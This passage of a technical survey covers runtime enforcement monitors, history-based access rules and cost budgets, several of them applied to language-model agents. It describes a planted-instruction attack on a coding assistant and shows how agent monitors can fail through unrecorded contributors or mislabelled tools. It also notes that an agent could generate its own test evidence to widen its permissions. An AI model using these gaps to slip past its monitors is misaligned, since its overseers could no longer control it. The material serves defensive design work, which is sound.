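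Halting the agent doesn't help either, because a halted agent can't answer anyone. Schneider illustrates this with a business that takes payment for a service. Once a customer has paid, an automaton can forbid the business to do anything except deliver, but the business can still comply by doing nothing.

Adding a deadline to a requirement to answer makes it a safety property, because the violation happens when the deadline passes. But a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce "answer within an hour", because time keeps passing after the agent stops. If the limit were a hundred of the agent's own steps instead, the monitor could enforce it by halting the agent before it exceeded the limit, though the client would still have no answer.

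*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) cites a result by Alpern and Schneider that any rule on single runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. A firm that wants each request answered without confidential material can therefore use a monitor for the safety part, keeping confidential material out, but it needs some other means of getting the answers written.

### Requirements that compare several runs

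The rule "the emails that outsiders receive must not depend on the contents of the deal file" fails the condition that it must be possible to check a policy against each run on its own.

Suppose the file contains either "buy" or "sell", and the agent then orders lunch from a caterer for either Thursday or Friday. If all four combinations are equally likely, the caterer learns nothing about the deal from the order. But if the runs that pair "buy" with Friday and "sell" with Thursday are removed, an order for Thursday means "buy". Each remaining run also belonged to the harmless set, so no test on single runs can distinguish the leaking agent from the harmless one. Schneider argues more generally that two values are uncorrelated across the set of all possible runs but may be correlated in a subset. This is a problem for a monitor because it can only remove runs.

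A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that gives the same protection. Suppose two runs of the office agent under the email ban differ only in the contents of the deal file. The agent has the same inputs in both runs until it opens the file, so if it also makes the same random choices, it sends the same outside emails up to that point. It sends none after opening the file, so outsiders receive the same emails in both runs.

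A monitor can prevent the leak without comparing runs by tracking who has read what, but it will also block harmless emails such as the lunch order. According to Schneider, every monitor said to prevent information flow actually enforces a stronger rule of this sort.

The substitute works only if the record covers every route by which the file's contents could reach the agent. If a colleague reads the file and emails the agent a summary, m stays at 0. The agent's inputs then differ between the two runs before it opens the file, so the argument no longer holds.

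### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Real monitors can often do more than halt a program. In their 2003 report, Ligatti and colleagues modelled monitors that can suppress single actions, monitors that can insert actions, and edit automata, which can do both. They required all of these monitors to be sound, meaning that everything a monitor lets out complies with the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already comply. Transparency is needed because a monitor that let nothing out would be sound for almost any rule.

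The extra powers add nothing if the monitor has to pass on each action of a compliant run before it considers the next one. If a rule isn't a safety property, some run that breaks it can still be repaired by later actions. The monitor has to alter that run at the point where it breaks the rule, in case the agent stops there. If the agent then makes the repair, the monitor has already changed a compliant run. This strict timing is often appropriate for interactive programs, which need the result of one action before they can choose the next. The office agent usually has the same need, since it can't summarise a file it hasn't read.

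The result assumes that the agent could attempt any sequence of actions. A monitor can enforce more rules if some sequences can be ruled out in advance. Suppose a program must close every resource it opens before it exits, and a tool has already added the closing instructions at every exit. Even a halting monitor can then let the program open resources, because the added instructions will close them.

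Delaying actions also changes which rules a monitor can enforce. The 2005 paper by Ligatti and colleagues shows how an edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program proceeds as if they had run, then release them once the series complies. For the rule about filing copies, the monitor would queue the outside email and report it to the agent as sent. When the agent files the copy, the monitor releases both together. If the agent never files it, the email never goes out. This turns "you must eventually file a copy" into "nothing goes out until you do" without making the agent do anything.

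Edit automata can enforce a large class of rules that Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program must eventually run an audit if it takes any action.

Overlapping requests fall outside the class. If requests keep arriving forever, each before the agent answers the previous one, the agent can answer every request and still always have at least one outstanding after the first arrives. A monitor that held back answers until no requests were outstanding would hold them back forever. The 2005 paper makes this argument about programs that open and close resources.

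Queuing emails while pretending they were sent works only while the agent doesn't need a reply. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the response, watch what the program does with it, and then decide not to send the email. Inserting an action can be just as difficult, for example when it needs a secret key that the monitor lacks.

Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by what the monitor can do with them. It may be able to both insert and suppress an action, only insert it (such as a delay), only suppress it (such as sending an email), or only observe it. They treat renewal properties as an upper limit on what monitors can enforce, because few real systems give a monitor full control over every action.

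### Events that a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) reworks Schneider's theorem for systems in which the monitor can't control some events, such as clock ticks. A monitor for a rule exists if and only if three conditions hold. First, every violating run must have a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant and whose last event the monitor could have stopped. Second, a computer must be able to decide whether a finite run is the beginning of some compliant run. Third, the empty run must comply.

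Consider two rules that are both safety properties in the ordinary sense, although a monitor can enforce only the first. The first rule forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the passage of time, but only a login can violate the rule, and the monitor can block logins. The second rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request, unless the system stops in the meantime. After three ticks without a delivery, the run still complies because the delivery could come next. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't stop time from passing.

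A monitor also can't enforce "the agent must never hold files from two competing clients" if a client can email the office agent a file unasked. The firm could reword the rule so that a violation depends on something the monitor controls. For example, an agent that has received files from both clients may not write to either.

Galletta's compiler makes this kind of check on Linux kernel policies. Basin and colleagues studied how hard the check is in general. For rules written as finite-state automata, an algorithm can always decide whether a rule is enforceable, although it may take very long in the worst cases. No algorithm can decide this for all rules that need an unlimited stack. One rule that needs such a stack is that after a failure, the system must undo all its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues.

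### Rules about the past as formulas

Writing an automaton by hand becomes laborious as rules combine. According to Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, it also forces the rule's writer to work out both what the monitor should enforce and how. The writer can instead state the rule as a logical formula and have a program derive the monitor.

Past-time temporal logic is a natural choice for rules about an agent's history. It adds operators such as "once" and "since" to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Once(p) is true if p holds now or held at some earlier step. *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring* (Bauer, Goré and Tiu, 2009) gives the usual definition of "since", in which (p since q) is true at step i if q held at some step j, no later than i, and p has held at every step after j up to and including i.

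A monitor can compute both from their previous values:

once(p) now = p now, or once(p) before

(p since q) now = q now, or [p now and (p since q) before]

The rule for "since" follows from the definition. If q holds now, there are no later steps to check, so the formula is true. If q doesn't hold now, the formula is true exactly when q held earlier and p has been true at every step since. This is equivalent to (p since q) being true at the previous step and p being true now. Before the first entry, the monitor sets both formulas to false.

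Suppose the employer relaxes the email ban so that a manager can approve outside email and later revoke the approval. Let d mean that the agent reads the deal file, a that the manager approves outside email, and r that the manager revokes the approval. The agent may email an outsider if once(d) is false or if ((not r) since a) is true.

| Step | New entry | once(d) | (not r) since a | Outside email allowed next? |
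|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads a public file | False | False | Yes |
| 2 | Agent reads the deal file | True | False | No |
| 3 | Manager approves | True | True | Yes |
| 4 | Agent emails an outsider | True | True | Yes |
| 5 | Manager revokes | True | False | No |

At step 4 there is no new approval, but the formula stays true because it was true at the previous step and there is no revocation. At step 5 "not r" is false, so the formula is false. The monitor stores two yes-or-no values and never looks back at earlier entries, so the millionth entry takes no more work than the first.

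*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Rosu, 2002) presents an algorithm that generates a checking program from any past-time formula. The program's running time is proportional to the length of the trace, and its memory depends only on the size of the formula. These formulas also suit a monitor that halts the agent, because whether one holds at a given step depends only on the trace up to that step. If the agent sends an email when the formula forbids it, nothing later in the trace can reverse that violation.

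### Rules that refer to data or count

Two stored values were enough because the rule involves only a few fixed events. To enforce the rule "The agent may delete a file only if it created that file", the monitor has to store the name of every file the agent created, so its memory grows with the number of files.

Bauer and colleagues' language can express rules that depend on a program's past actions. In one of their examples, a program may open a file for writing only if the file is in a particular directory, the program created it, and the program has not connected to a remote site or started another process. They also write the Chinese Wall policy as a formula.

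To keep these rules checkable, a formula can refer to all objects of some kind only if they appear in the history. A rule can therefore cover every payment the customer made, but not every amount the customer didn't pay, because there are infinitely many such amounts. If formulas could combine unrestricted statements of that type with arithmetic, no algorithm could check them all. Even with the restriction, checking is PSPACE-complete when the rule and the history can both vary, so the known methods may take exponential time. Firms usually check a fixed rule, for which the time grows only polynomially with the length of the history. Checking may still become slower as the history grows, unlike with the two stored values.

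Bauer and colleagues also add an operator that counts how often a formula has held. To check a rule that uses this operator, the monitor must store a number instead of the single bit that "once" needs. If the rule sets a fixed cap, the monitor can stop counting when it reaches the cap.

A record may be incomplete. For example, an entry may show that someone made a payment but not how much it was. A monitor could check whether the history would comply for at least one possible amount, or for every possible amount. A cautious monitor should require compliance for every possible amount, since otherwise it may permit an action that the actual amount would rule out. Bauer and colleagues show that both checks are undecidable in general, but that an algorithm can perform them if formulas use only simple arithmetic and never multiply one unknown by another.

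### Remembering events without their order

Some monitors need much less memory. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied shallow-history automata, which store the set of events that have occurred but not their order or frequency. With n kinds of event, there are at most 2ⁿ states. Because this set can only grow, the state changes at most n times, however long the agent runs.

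This is enough for the original email ban, which depends only on whether the set contains the reading of the deal file, and for some rules that seem to be about order. If the agent may delete a file only after an approval, the monitor checks whether the set contains the approval when the agent tries to delete the file. It doesn't have to store which came first, because it would have blocked any deletion that came before the approval.

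Sets are also easy to combine. If two agents share a task and their clocks disagree, a monitor can merge their histories without working out the order of events. It would then catch it if one agent read the deal file and the other wrote to the client.

The loss of order matters when the order of two events changes what should be allowed next. In the five-step example, the manager approved outside email and then revoked the approval. If she had revoked first and approved afterwards, the monitor would hold the same set of events and have to treat the two histories alike. If it permits outside email in both cases, her revocation has no effect, and if it forbids outside email in both, she can never renew an approval she has withdrawn. A designer could avoid this by numbering the events ("approval 1", "revocation 1", "approval 2"), but each new number adds another kind of event to remember, so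 the monitor's memory would no longer have a fixed limit.

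## Rules under which permissions only shrink

The original email ban, which Fong's monitor can enforce, is a tightening rule: if h ≤ h′, then P(h′) ⊆ P(h). Designers usually build such rules from labels, and many of the rules' strengths and weaknesses result from this.

### Labels that stay attached

The monitor keeps a set of labels L(h), which starts empty. Each action a has a fixed, possibly empty set of labels λ(a), which the monitor adds to L(h) when the action runs. L(h) is therefore the union of λ(a) over all the actions in h. A function Q maps the labels to the set of permitted actions, so P(h) = Q(L(h)). The designer must choose Q so that adding labels never permits new actions: if L ⊆ L′, then Q(L′) ⊆ Q(L).

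Any rule built this way is tightening. If h ≤ h′, every action in h is also in h′, so L(h) ⊆ L(h′) and P(h′) ⊆ P(h). For the office agent, reading the deal file adds the label "deal", and Q excludes outside email whenever that label is present. Q can also depend on combinations of labels. For example, a firm might let an agent read client data or text from strangers, but forbid outside email once it has read both.

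Once the rule forbids an action, that action stays forbidden however the record continues. Therefore P(h) is always contained in P(∅), the permitted set for the empty record, and before the agent starts, a reviewer can look up every action it could ever be allowed to take.

The order of past actions doesn't affect the agent's final permissions, because a union doesn't depend on order. The order does affect how much the agent gets done. If the agent emails the caterer before reading the deal file, it completes both tasks, but if it reads the file first, it can't send the email.

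Under a tightening rule, the order of entries in the record can affect an agent's permissions if the labels depend on more than the action itself. Suppose the monitor adds the label "deal" only when the agent reads the file before the record shows that the deal has been announced. An agent that reads the file and then sees the announcement keeps the label permanently. An agent that sees the announcement first never gets the label, so its permissions differ even though its record contains the same entries.

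### Missing and false entries

If the record is missing an entry, the monitor may lack labels it should have, so it permits everything it should and possibly more. If the record contains an entry for something that never happened, the monitor may have extra labels and permit too little. With enabling rules, a missing entry can make the monitor permit too little, and a false entry can make it permit too much.

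| Rule | An entry is missing | Someone adds a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening: no outside email after reading the deal file | Too lax: the agent can leak the terms | Too strict: the agent can't write to clients |
| Enabling: no deletion without a manager's approval | Too strict: the agent can't delete a file it should | Too lax: the agent deletes a file nobody released |

This result holds only if each label depends on the action alone. The prefix definition compares a record with its continuations, so it doesn't cover a record that has lost an entry from the middle. Under the rule about announced deals, if the record loses the announcement, the monitor is too strict because it treats a harmless read as confidential.

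A firm that relies on tightening rules should therefore put most of its effort into complete mediation, so that every action is recorded. With enabling rules, it should focus mainly on who can write an approval. An attacker who can only add entries can't use a tightening rule to gain permissions, but he can disrupt the agent's work. For example, he could trick the office agent into opening the deal file, which would stop it from answering clients for the rest of the day.

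### The Chinese Wall

The Chinese Wall policy fits the same construction. Suppose a firm advises Bank A and Bank B, which compete. When an analyst opens a Bank A file, she gets the label "Bank A", which forbids her from opening any other bank's files. She may still open more of Bank A's files, but she could have opened any of them from the start, so opening the first one gives her no new permission.

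Brewer and Nash prove that, to cover every company, a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest group of competitors, which means two for the banks. Even that may not be enough. In one of their examples, five analysts each cover a different motor company, but all five choose Oil Company A. Nobody can then open Oil Company B's files, although every choice complied with the rule.

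Controlling what analysts read doesn't prevent indirect leaks. Suppose one analyst covers Bank A and Oil Company A, and another covers Bank B and Oil Company A. If the first copies Bank A's figures into the oil company's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let an analyst write to a company's files only if she can't read confidential information about any other company. They prove that each company's confidential information then stays in its own files. The rule is very restrictive, since an analyst who has opened the files of two companies can write to neither.

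They also require a single record for each person, rather than one for each program she uses. Otherwise she could open Bank A's files in one program and Bank B's in another.

### Low-water marks and execution history

While the Chinese Wall protects secrecy, Biba's low-water-mark rule, from a 1977 report, protects integrity by keeping unreliable information from corrupting reliable data. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes the rule as lowering a program's integrity level when the program takes in information from a lower level. If a program at level i reads a file at level j, the program's new level is min(i, j).

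Suppose the firm's accounts are at level 3, a colleague's notes at level 2 and a web page at level 1, and a program may write only to files at or below its own level. A program that starts at level 3 and reads the web page falls to level 1. It can no longer write to the accounts or the notes, and reading the accounts again doesn't raise its level. The lowest level it has read takes the place of the label set. According to Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, a system called LOMAC brought the rule to ordinary computers in 2000 and faced a conflict between usefulness and security.

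Abadi and Fournet's scheme intersects the rights of all the code that has run, so each piece of code works like a label that forbids everything outside its own rights.

They proposed this as a replacement for stack inspection, which Java and Microsoft's .NET used at the time. Stack inspection intersects the rights of only the code that has not yet returned. Suppose a trusted library calls an untrusted method m and, after m returns, deletes the file named in a variable s. The method may have changed s to the name of an important file. Stack inspection permits the deletion because m is no longer on the stack. The history-based rule blocks it if m had no right to delete files.

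The rule also works for programs that split into parallel threads. Each new thread starts with its parent's rights, and when two threads join, the program keeps only the rights that both still have. If the possible rights form a small fixed set, a short string of bits can store them. Abadi and Fournet had not yet built the design into .NET and gave no detailed performance measurements.

### Session properties that outlast access

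Reading a text can be as risky for a language-model agent as running untrusted code, because the text may contain instructions that the model follows. Revoking the agent's access to the text afterwards doesn't help much, since the text is still in the context that the model uses to choose its next step.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent extra permissions on temporary leases, which can expire and be renewed. Each permission has properties, such as exposure to untrusted input (U), access to sensitive data (S), or a channel that can send data out or change things (X). The session acquires these properties when the permission is granted, even if the agent never uses it, and keeps them after the lease ends. A ceiling lists the combinations of properties that no session may have, such as U, S and X together.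 The system refuses any request that would complete a forbidden combination with the properties the session already has.

In the example, someone asks a coding assistant to summarise the issues in a public code repository. One issue contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. Reading the issues gives the session U, and opening a private repository gives it S. At minute 96 the assistant asks to submit a change to the public repository, which would add X, and the system refuses. By minute 111 the assistant has lost all access to private code because a numerical budget has run out. It asks again at minute 125, and the system refuses because the session still has S. This was a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the design, so it isn't evidence of how well the system would work with real agents.

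The guarantee is that no session ever acquires a forbidden combination, whatever the model does. Parkinson and colleagues base their guarantees on four assumptions:

- Every route by which the agent can act passes through the component that issues its credentials.
- The agent's starting permissions comply with the ceiling.
- Someone has labelled every permission's properties correctly.
- Credentials expire with their leases, and the system can revoke them within a known time.

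They consider the first assumption the most demanding, because tools may hold their own credentials, unknown to the issuer. The third is also fragile. If someone labels a tool as having no outside channel when it has one, the forbidden combination gets through.

### Limits set by everyone who contributed

In Conflux, the labels are the people and agents whose information influenced an action, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call principals. Before an action runs, the monitor looks up each principal in the organisation's existing access-control system. If X is the set of principals, the permitted set is

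Permitted(X) = {a ∈ A : every u in X is authorised to do a}.

A new principal adds a condition and removes none, so the set can only shrink as X grows, provided the organisation's permissions stay the same. The monitor uses their current version, so the set can grow if the organisation gives somebody a new right.

Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from a report that Ben wrote. The agent may do so only if both Ava and Ben are authorised to make that update. If an outsider wrote the report, the monitor blocks the update because the outsider lacks that authorisation. It doesn't need to check the report for malicious instructions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show that a monitor can't provide this guarantee from the text alone. The same words might come from an authorised colleague or an attacker, and a deterministic filter that receives only the words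 must treat both cases alike.

The paper proves that no action goes ahead if any principal who influenced it lacks permission for it. The proof assumes that the monitor checks every action the rule covers, and that the software applies the rule correctly, rechecks each action immediately before running it, and runs exactly what it checked. The set of principals must be known and not empty. The record must also name every principal whose input influenced the action, which the paper considers the most contestable assumption. This assumption fails if a user copies an attacker's text into a new document that names only the user as its author. It also fails if an attacker controls a gateway that delivers one honest message and holds back another, because the record names the sender and not the gateway.

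The theorem doesn't cover messages, which Conflux leaves to separate rules on disclosure, so it would not by itself stop the office agent's outside email.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of recording principals on 351 artificial cases, without using a language model. The agent could complete the task safely in 208 of these cases, and another 48 were open to attack.

| Principals in the record | Average number | Safe tasks wrongly denied | Vulnerable cases left open |
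|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 1.00 | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have contributed | 8.62 | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Only those who actually contributed | 3.08 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

In the first two rows, records that left out contributors exposed every vulnerable case, while records that named too many blocked about a sixth of the safe work. The last row has the best results, but it requires the system to know who really contributed, and the system was given that information in the experiment. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also ran Conflux on AgentDojo, but only on tasks that read data, so those runs couldn't test whether it blocks harmful actions.

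### When labels pile up

The main objection to tightening rules is that an agent collects labels until it can do nothing useful. Banerjee, Naumann and Marco Pistoia describe history-based control as safe but say that it may stop authorised code from running. If each contributor may perform 90% of the possible actions, independently of the others, an agent with ten contributors keeps only about 35% of them. In a real firm, colleagues' permissions overlap more than this, so the loss would be slower. But under Conflux's rule, reading one web page by a stranger with no rights in the firm leaves the agent with no permitted actions.

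An agent can sometimes avoid losing a permission it needs by taking the sensitive action before it reads an outsider's document, or by reading the document in a separate branch that shares nothing with the rest of the task. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give the example of two documents by different authors, where each document is needed for a different action that only that document's author may perform. An agent that reads both documents first can perform neither action. They suggest doing one action before reading the second document, but by their own rule the first author's limits would still apply to the second action. The second action therefore has to run in a branch that never read the first document. This keeps the full guarantee as long as the branches are really separate. If a single action needs both documents, no order will work.

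#### New sessions

Starting a new session clears the labels. A firm can restart a software agent without its old context, whereas an analyst can't forget what she has read. The guarantee therefore covers only one session at a time. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, only the credential issuer can create a session, and only when an owner starts a task, so an agent can't clear its own labels. They also assume that the system discards the old session's context, memory and caches. Notes that the agent saved to a shared folder would carry information into the next session without the labels. Conflux avoids this by having each new document inherit all the principals behind the work that produced it, but then the labels come back as soon as the agent opens the notes.

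A new session doesn't help if the task requires the forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code to a public repository. Any session that does this has to read the private code again.

#### Declassification

A firm can also have a trusted person or program remove the sensitive part of a document and release the rest without the label. Brewer and Nash allow this for company data disguised so that nobody can tell which company it describes. Every analyst may read the disguised data, which makes general comparisons possible again.

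The guarantee then depends on how well the disguise works. Brewer and Nash assume that an effective disguise is possible, but note that it requires enough data to keep readers from working out the source. With only two banks, the disguise would probably fail, because an analyst who knows Bank A's figures would recognise the others as Bank B's. Having a language model write a clean summary is also risky if the model has read planted instructions, because they may influence the summary.

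#### Release by a person

Parkinson and colleagues suggest that an owner could approve an exception for a single use. This gives up the guarantee that a forbidden action stays forbidden. The exception is an enabling rule, so a forged or careless approval becomes a danger. They cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. That figure doesn't show how many requests deserved approval, but it gives little reason to expect close scrutiny.

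In Abadi and Fournet's scheme, code can restore lost rights without a person having to respond, but safety then depends on whether the programmer made the code check what had happened before restoring them.

#### Finer labels

More precise labeling slows the accumulation of labels without removing any. In the Conflux experiment, recording actual contributors instead of possible ones cut wrongful denials from 35 to 0. The firm could label only the pages of the deal file that contain the terms. The office agent could then read the guest list for the signing dinner and still write to the caterer.

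The firm gives up a margin of safety in return, because a label on the whole file also covers confidential details on pages that nobody thought to mark. Each detail that labels on selected pages miss makes the rule too lax, just as a missing entry does.

### Approvals that accumulate

Many coding agents store their users' approvals so that they don't have to ask again. If nothing removes these approvals, the set of permitted actions can only grow. It can also only grow in the framework by Esterhuyse and colleagues, where statements such as a patient's consent are never lost. This helps hospitals, which can't always show each other all their policies because the policies may reveal something about a patient. Since a missing statement can never make a forbidden action look permitted, a hospital needs only enough statements to justify its own action.

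Stored approvals are more troublesome because a user gives one for a particular task and the program may apply it to others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, measured how quickly this happens in ordinary use. They built up approvals from harmless tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They then calculated what fraction of actions from other tasks would now run without a new request, counting only actions that would have needed approval at the start.

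The fraction was 1.00 for Goose after one task. For Gemini CLI, it rose from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. Codex and OpenCode reached only 0.12 and 0.11 after 64 tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to how broadly each program reuses an approval and how much later actions overlap with earlier ones. The figures measure how far permissions widened, not how much harm resulted.

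One way to contain this growth is to set a limit that no approval or record of good behaviour can raise. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) has the user fix a ceiling B, a set of effects, when first authorising the agent. Within B, the agent's active permissions may shrink at any time and may grow when the agent meets specified conditions, such as passing tests. If the system proposes new permissions, the monitor grants only those inside B.

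Their non-amplification theorem states that no protected effect ever falls outside the ceilings that users have set. For an action a at time t, let Eff(a) be the effects it really has, Req(a) the effects the monitor checked, and Pₜ the active permissions. The proof is the chain

Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B.

The first step assumes that the monitor never underestimates what an action will do. The second holds because the monitor admits only actions whose checked effects are permitted, and the third holds because the monitor cuts every proposal down to B. The theorem also assumes that mediation is complete, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that any authority the agent passes to another agent stays within a user's ceiling.

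This guarantee is weaker than that of a tightening rule, which keeps permissions within their starting set and also makes every later loss permanent. If B includes both reading the deal file and sending outside email, an agent under the ceiling alone can still leak the terms. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover information flow between individually permitted effects.

They also warn against treating an agent's good record as a security limit. An agent that can run its own tests may be able to produce the evidence it needs to reach B, so a limit below B requires outside evidence, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature. Because evidence accumulates, permissions would tend to rise to B and stay there. Zhang and Zhang propose removing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a certain number of steps. The agent could earn them back the same way, so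 this reduces the authority it typically holds but not the maximum. They have not yet measured how often permissions drift in practice or how often users would have to reauthorise an agent.

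## Budgets on accumulated cost or harm

A label changes an agent's permissions the first time something happens. That suits the deal file, where a single leak is harmful, but many actions are acceptable a few times and worrying when repeated many times. An employer may not mind the office agent sending three outside emails but still want it to stop well before fifty. A budget assigns each action a score and blocks any action that would take the total over a fixed limit.

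Suppose the limit B is 10, an outside email costs 2, a deletion costs 5 and everything else is free. Let c(a) be the price of action a, and C(h) the total price of the actions in record h. The monitor then permits

P(h) = {a ∈ A : c(a) ≤ B − C(h)}.

| Latest action | Budget left | Outside email next? | Deletion next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Outside email | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Outside email | 6 | Yes | Yes |
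| Deletion | 1 | No | No |

After two emails and one deletion, the agent has 1 unit of its budget left, which is too little for another action of either kind. It can still read files and write to colleagues. The monitor stores a single number, however long the record gets.

### Three meanings of "at most 10"

Most research on budgets comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The standard model in this research is the constrained Markov decision process, which extends the Markov decision process described earlier with a cost for each action in each state and a limit B. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward on average while respecting the limit. When costs are partly random, "respecting the limit" can mean three things. Let cₜ be the cost of step t in a run of H steps.

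- On average over runs: E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ B.
- In almost every run: Pr(c₁ + … + c_H ≤ B) = 1.
- At every moment of almost every run: Pr(c₁ + … + c_k ≤ B for every k from 1 to H) = 1.

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero.

A policy that spends 20 in half its runs and nothing in the rest has an average of 10. It meets a limit of 10 on average, even though half its runs spend twice the budget, but it fails the other two tests.

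Those two tests differ only if costs can be negative. A run that accumulates a cost of 12 and then incurs a cost of -4 finishes at 8, which is within the limit, but it exceeded the limit along the way. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the strictest of the three tests an anytime constraint. In their example, the budget is a car's fuel tank and a refuelling stop has a negative cost. A car that runs out of fuel is stranded even if there is a station further along the road or its average consumption across trips is low.

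If costs are never negative, the total can't fall, so a run that exceeds the limit at any moment also exceeds it at the end. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses this to replace one limit on the final total with a limit on the running total at every step, which an agent can check during the run.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

An agent that must stay within a budget in every run needs to know how much of it has been used. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example that has one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With a damage budget of 3, the best plan is to go left three times and then right. A policy based only on the state goes left with the same probability each time. If that probability is above zero,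 the agent will sometimes go left four times, so the only safe policy is to always go right, which earns the least.

Counting steps would solve that example, but not one with random costs. Suppose the first of two steps costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the second offers a valuable action that costs 10. An agent that knows its total cost so far can take the action whenever the first step cost 0, but an agent that knows only which step it has reached can never take it, because half the time the total would come to 20. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

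As with the email ban, the solution is to add the missing memory to the state, which is called state augmentation. Here the memory is the remaining budget z, which starts at B and falls by the cost of each action. The requirement that z never drops below zero then depends only on the current pair (s, z). Castellano and colleagues prove that policies based on this pair can do as well as policies that use the whole history when each step causes either one unit of damage or none. McMahan and Zhu prove a similar result for more general costs.

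### Sauté RL

Sootla and colleagues also allow for discounting, which counts a cost t steps in the future at γᵗ times its face value, for some γ between 0 and 1. After step t, the remaining budget is

wₜ = B − (c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗcₜ).

Updating w requires knowing the time, because the next cost has to be multiplied by the right power of γ. To remove that dependence, they track zₜ = wₜ₋₁ / γᵗ instead. Substituting gives

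zₜ₊₁ = (wₜ₋₁ − γᵗcₜ) / γᵗ⁺¹ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ, with z₀ = B.

The update is therefore z′ = (z − cost) / γ at every step.

Dividing by γ increases the remaining budget when γ is below 1. If B is 10 and γ is 0.9, an agent that uses 1 has (10 − 1) / 0.9 = 10 left, so it can use 1 at every step forever. This would work poorly for limiting deletions, since a file deleted next month is as lost as one deleted today. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 for the budget in their experiments, which reduces the update to subtraction.

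They then replace the constraint with a change to the objective. The agent minimises a task cost, which measures how badly it does its job. The reshaped task cost equals the original while z ≥ 0 and is infinite once z < 0, so a policy with a finite expected total must stay within the budget with probability one. Learning algorithms can't work with infinite values, so in practice the penalty is a large number n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable result approaches that of the infinite penalty as n grows. For any given n, though, the agent may still risk a small chance of exceeding the budget if the gain is large enough. The penalty influences what the agent learns, but unlike a monitor, it doesn't block actions.

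They tested the method in 2022 on simulated control tasks. The budgets were 30 for swinging up a pendulum, 40 for balancing a double pendulum, 10 for a robot arm avoiding a forbidden region, and 20 for a robot navigating around hazards. They trained each agent from five random starting points and tested each result on 100 runs. The comparison methods limited average cost. Most were Lagrangian methods, which penalize the agent for exceeding the budget and adjust the penalty during training.

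On the pendulum task, three standard learning algorithms combined with Sauté RL stayed within the budget in every test run, while the comparison methods sometimes exceeded it. On the double pendulum, the comparison methods met the budget on average, but exceeded it from some starting positions and stayed below it from others. On the navigation task, a few Sauté runs also exceeded the budget, and the agents did worse on average at the task itself. Even the results without violations don't show safety with probability one, because 500 independent runs without a violation would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.6%.

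Sootla and colleagues also tested what the remaining budget contributes. Without it, the double-pendulum agent became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and did its task much worse. Removing it made little difference on the single pendulum, because the test runs started from similar positions and used up their budgets at similar rates. Agents trained with a budget of 60 also worked about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those amounts, although a few runs exceeded the budget. Agents can still exceed their budgets during training, which Sootla and colleagues leave as an open problem.

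### Budgets that can grow back

Three papers from 2026 extend the idea to harder settings, and in each of them an agent can regain room to spend.

An agent can be within its budget and still be unable to avoid exceeding it later. For example, an agent with 4 units of budget left might take an action that adds no cost now but commits it to a cost of 5 later. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, rule out such actions in advance. For each action, they estimate Q, the lowest expected total cost from that action onward, and bar the action if Q exceeds the remaining budget.

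Randomness makes this harder. Suppose the agent has 6 left, and a free action leads with equal probability to a state where it must spend 10 or a state where it need spend nothing. Q is 5, so the rule permits the action. If the agent is unlucky, it has 6 left and needs 10, and the rule then permits nothing at all. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a "soft" budget. With V(s′) as the lowest expected cost from the next state, the update is

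z′ = V(s′) + (z − Q(s, a)) / γ.

If we ignore the discount, bad luck raises the budget from 6 to 10 + (6 − 5) = 11, and good luck lowers it to 1. The average is still 6, so the method keeps the expected cost within the limit, but an unlucky agent gets a larger budget and can exceed the original one.

Their agents learned from recorded data and kept the average cost within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks, which no competing method did. On one task, however, the cost averaged 0.79 of the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been well over the limit. They also trained an agent on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent had a 26% rate of close encounters with other vessels, compared with 30% for the human captains, and reached its destination in 88% of runs. One competing method cut the rate to 11% but never reached the destination.

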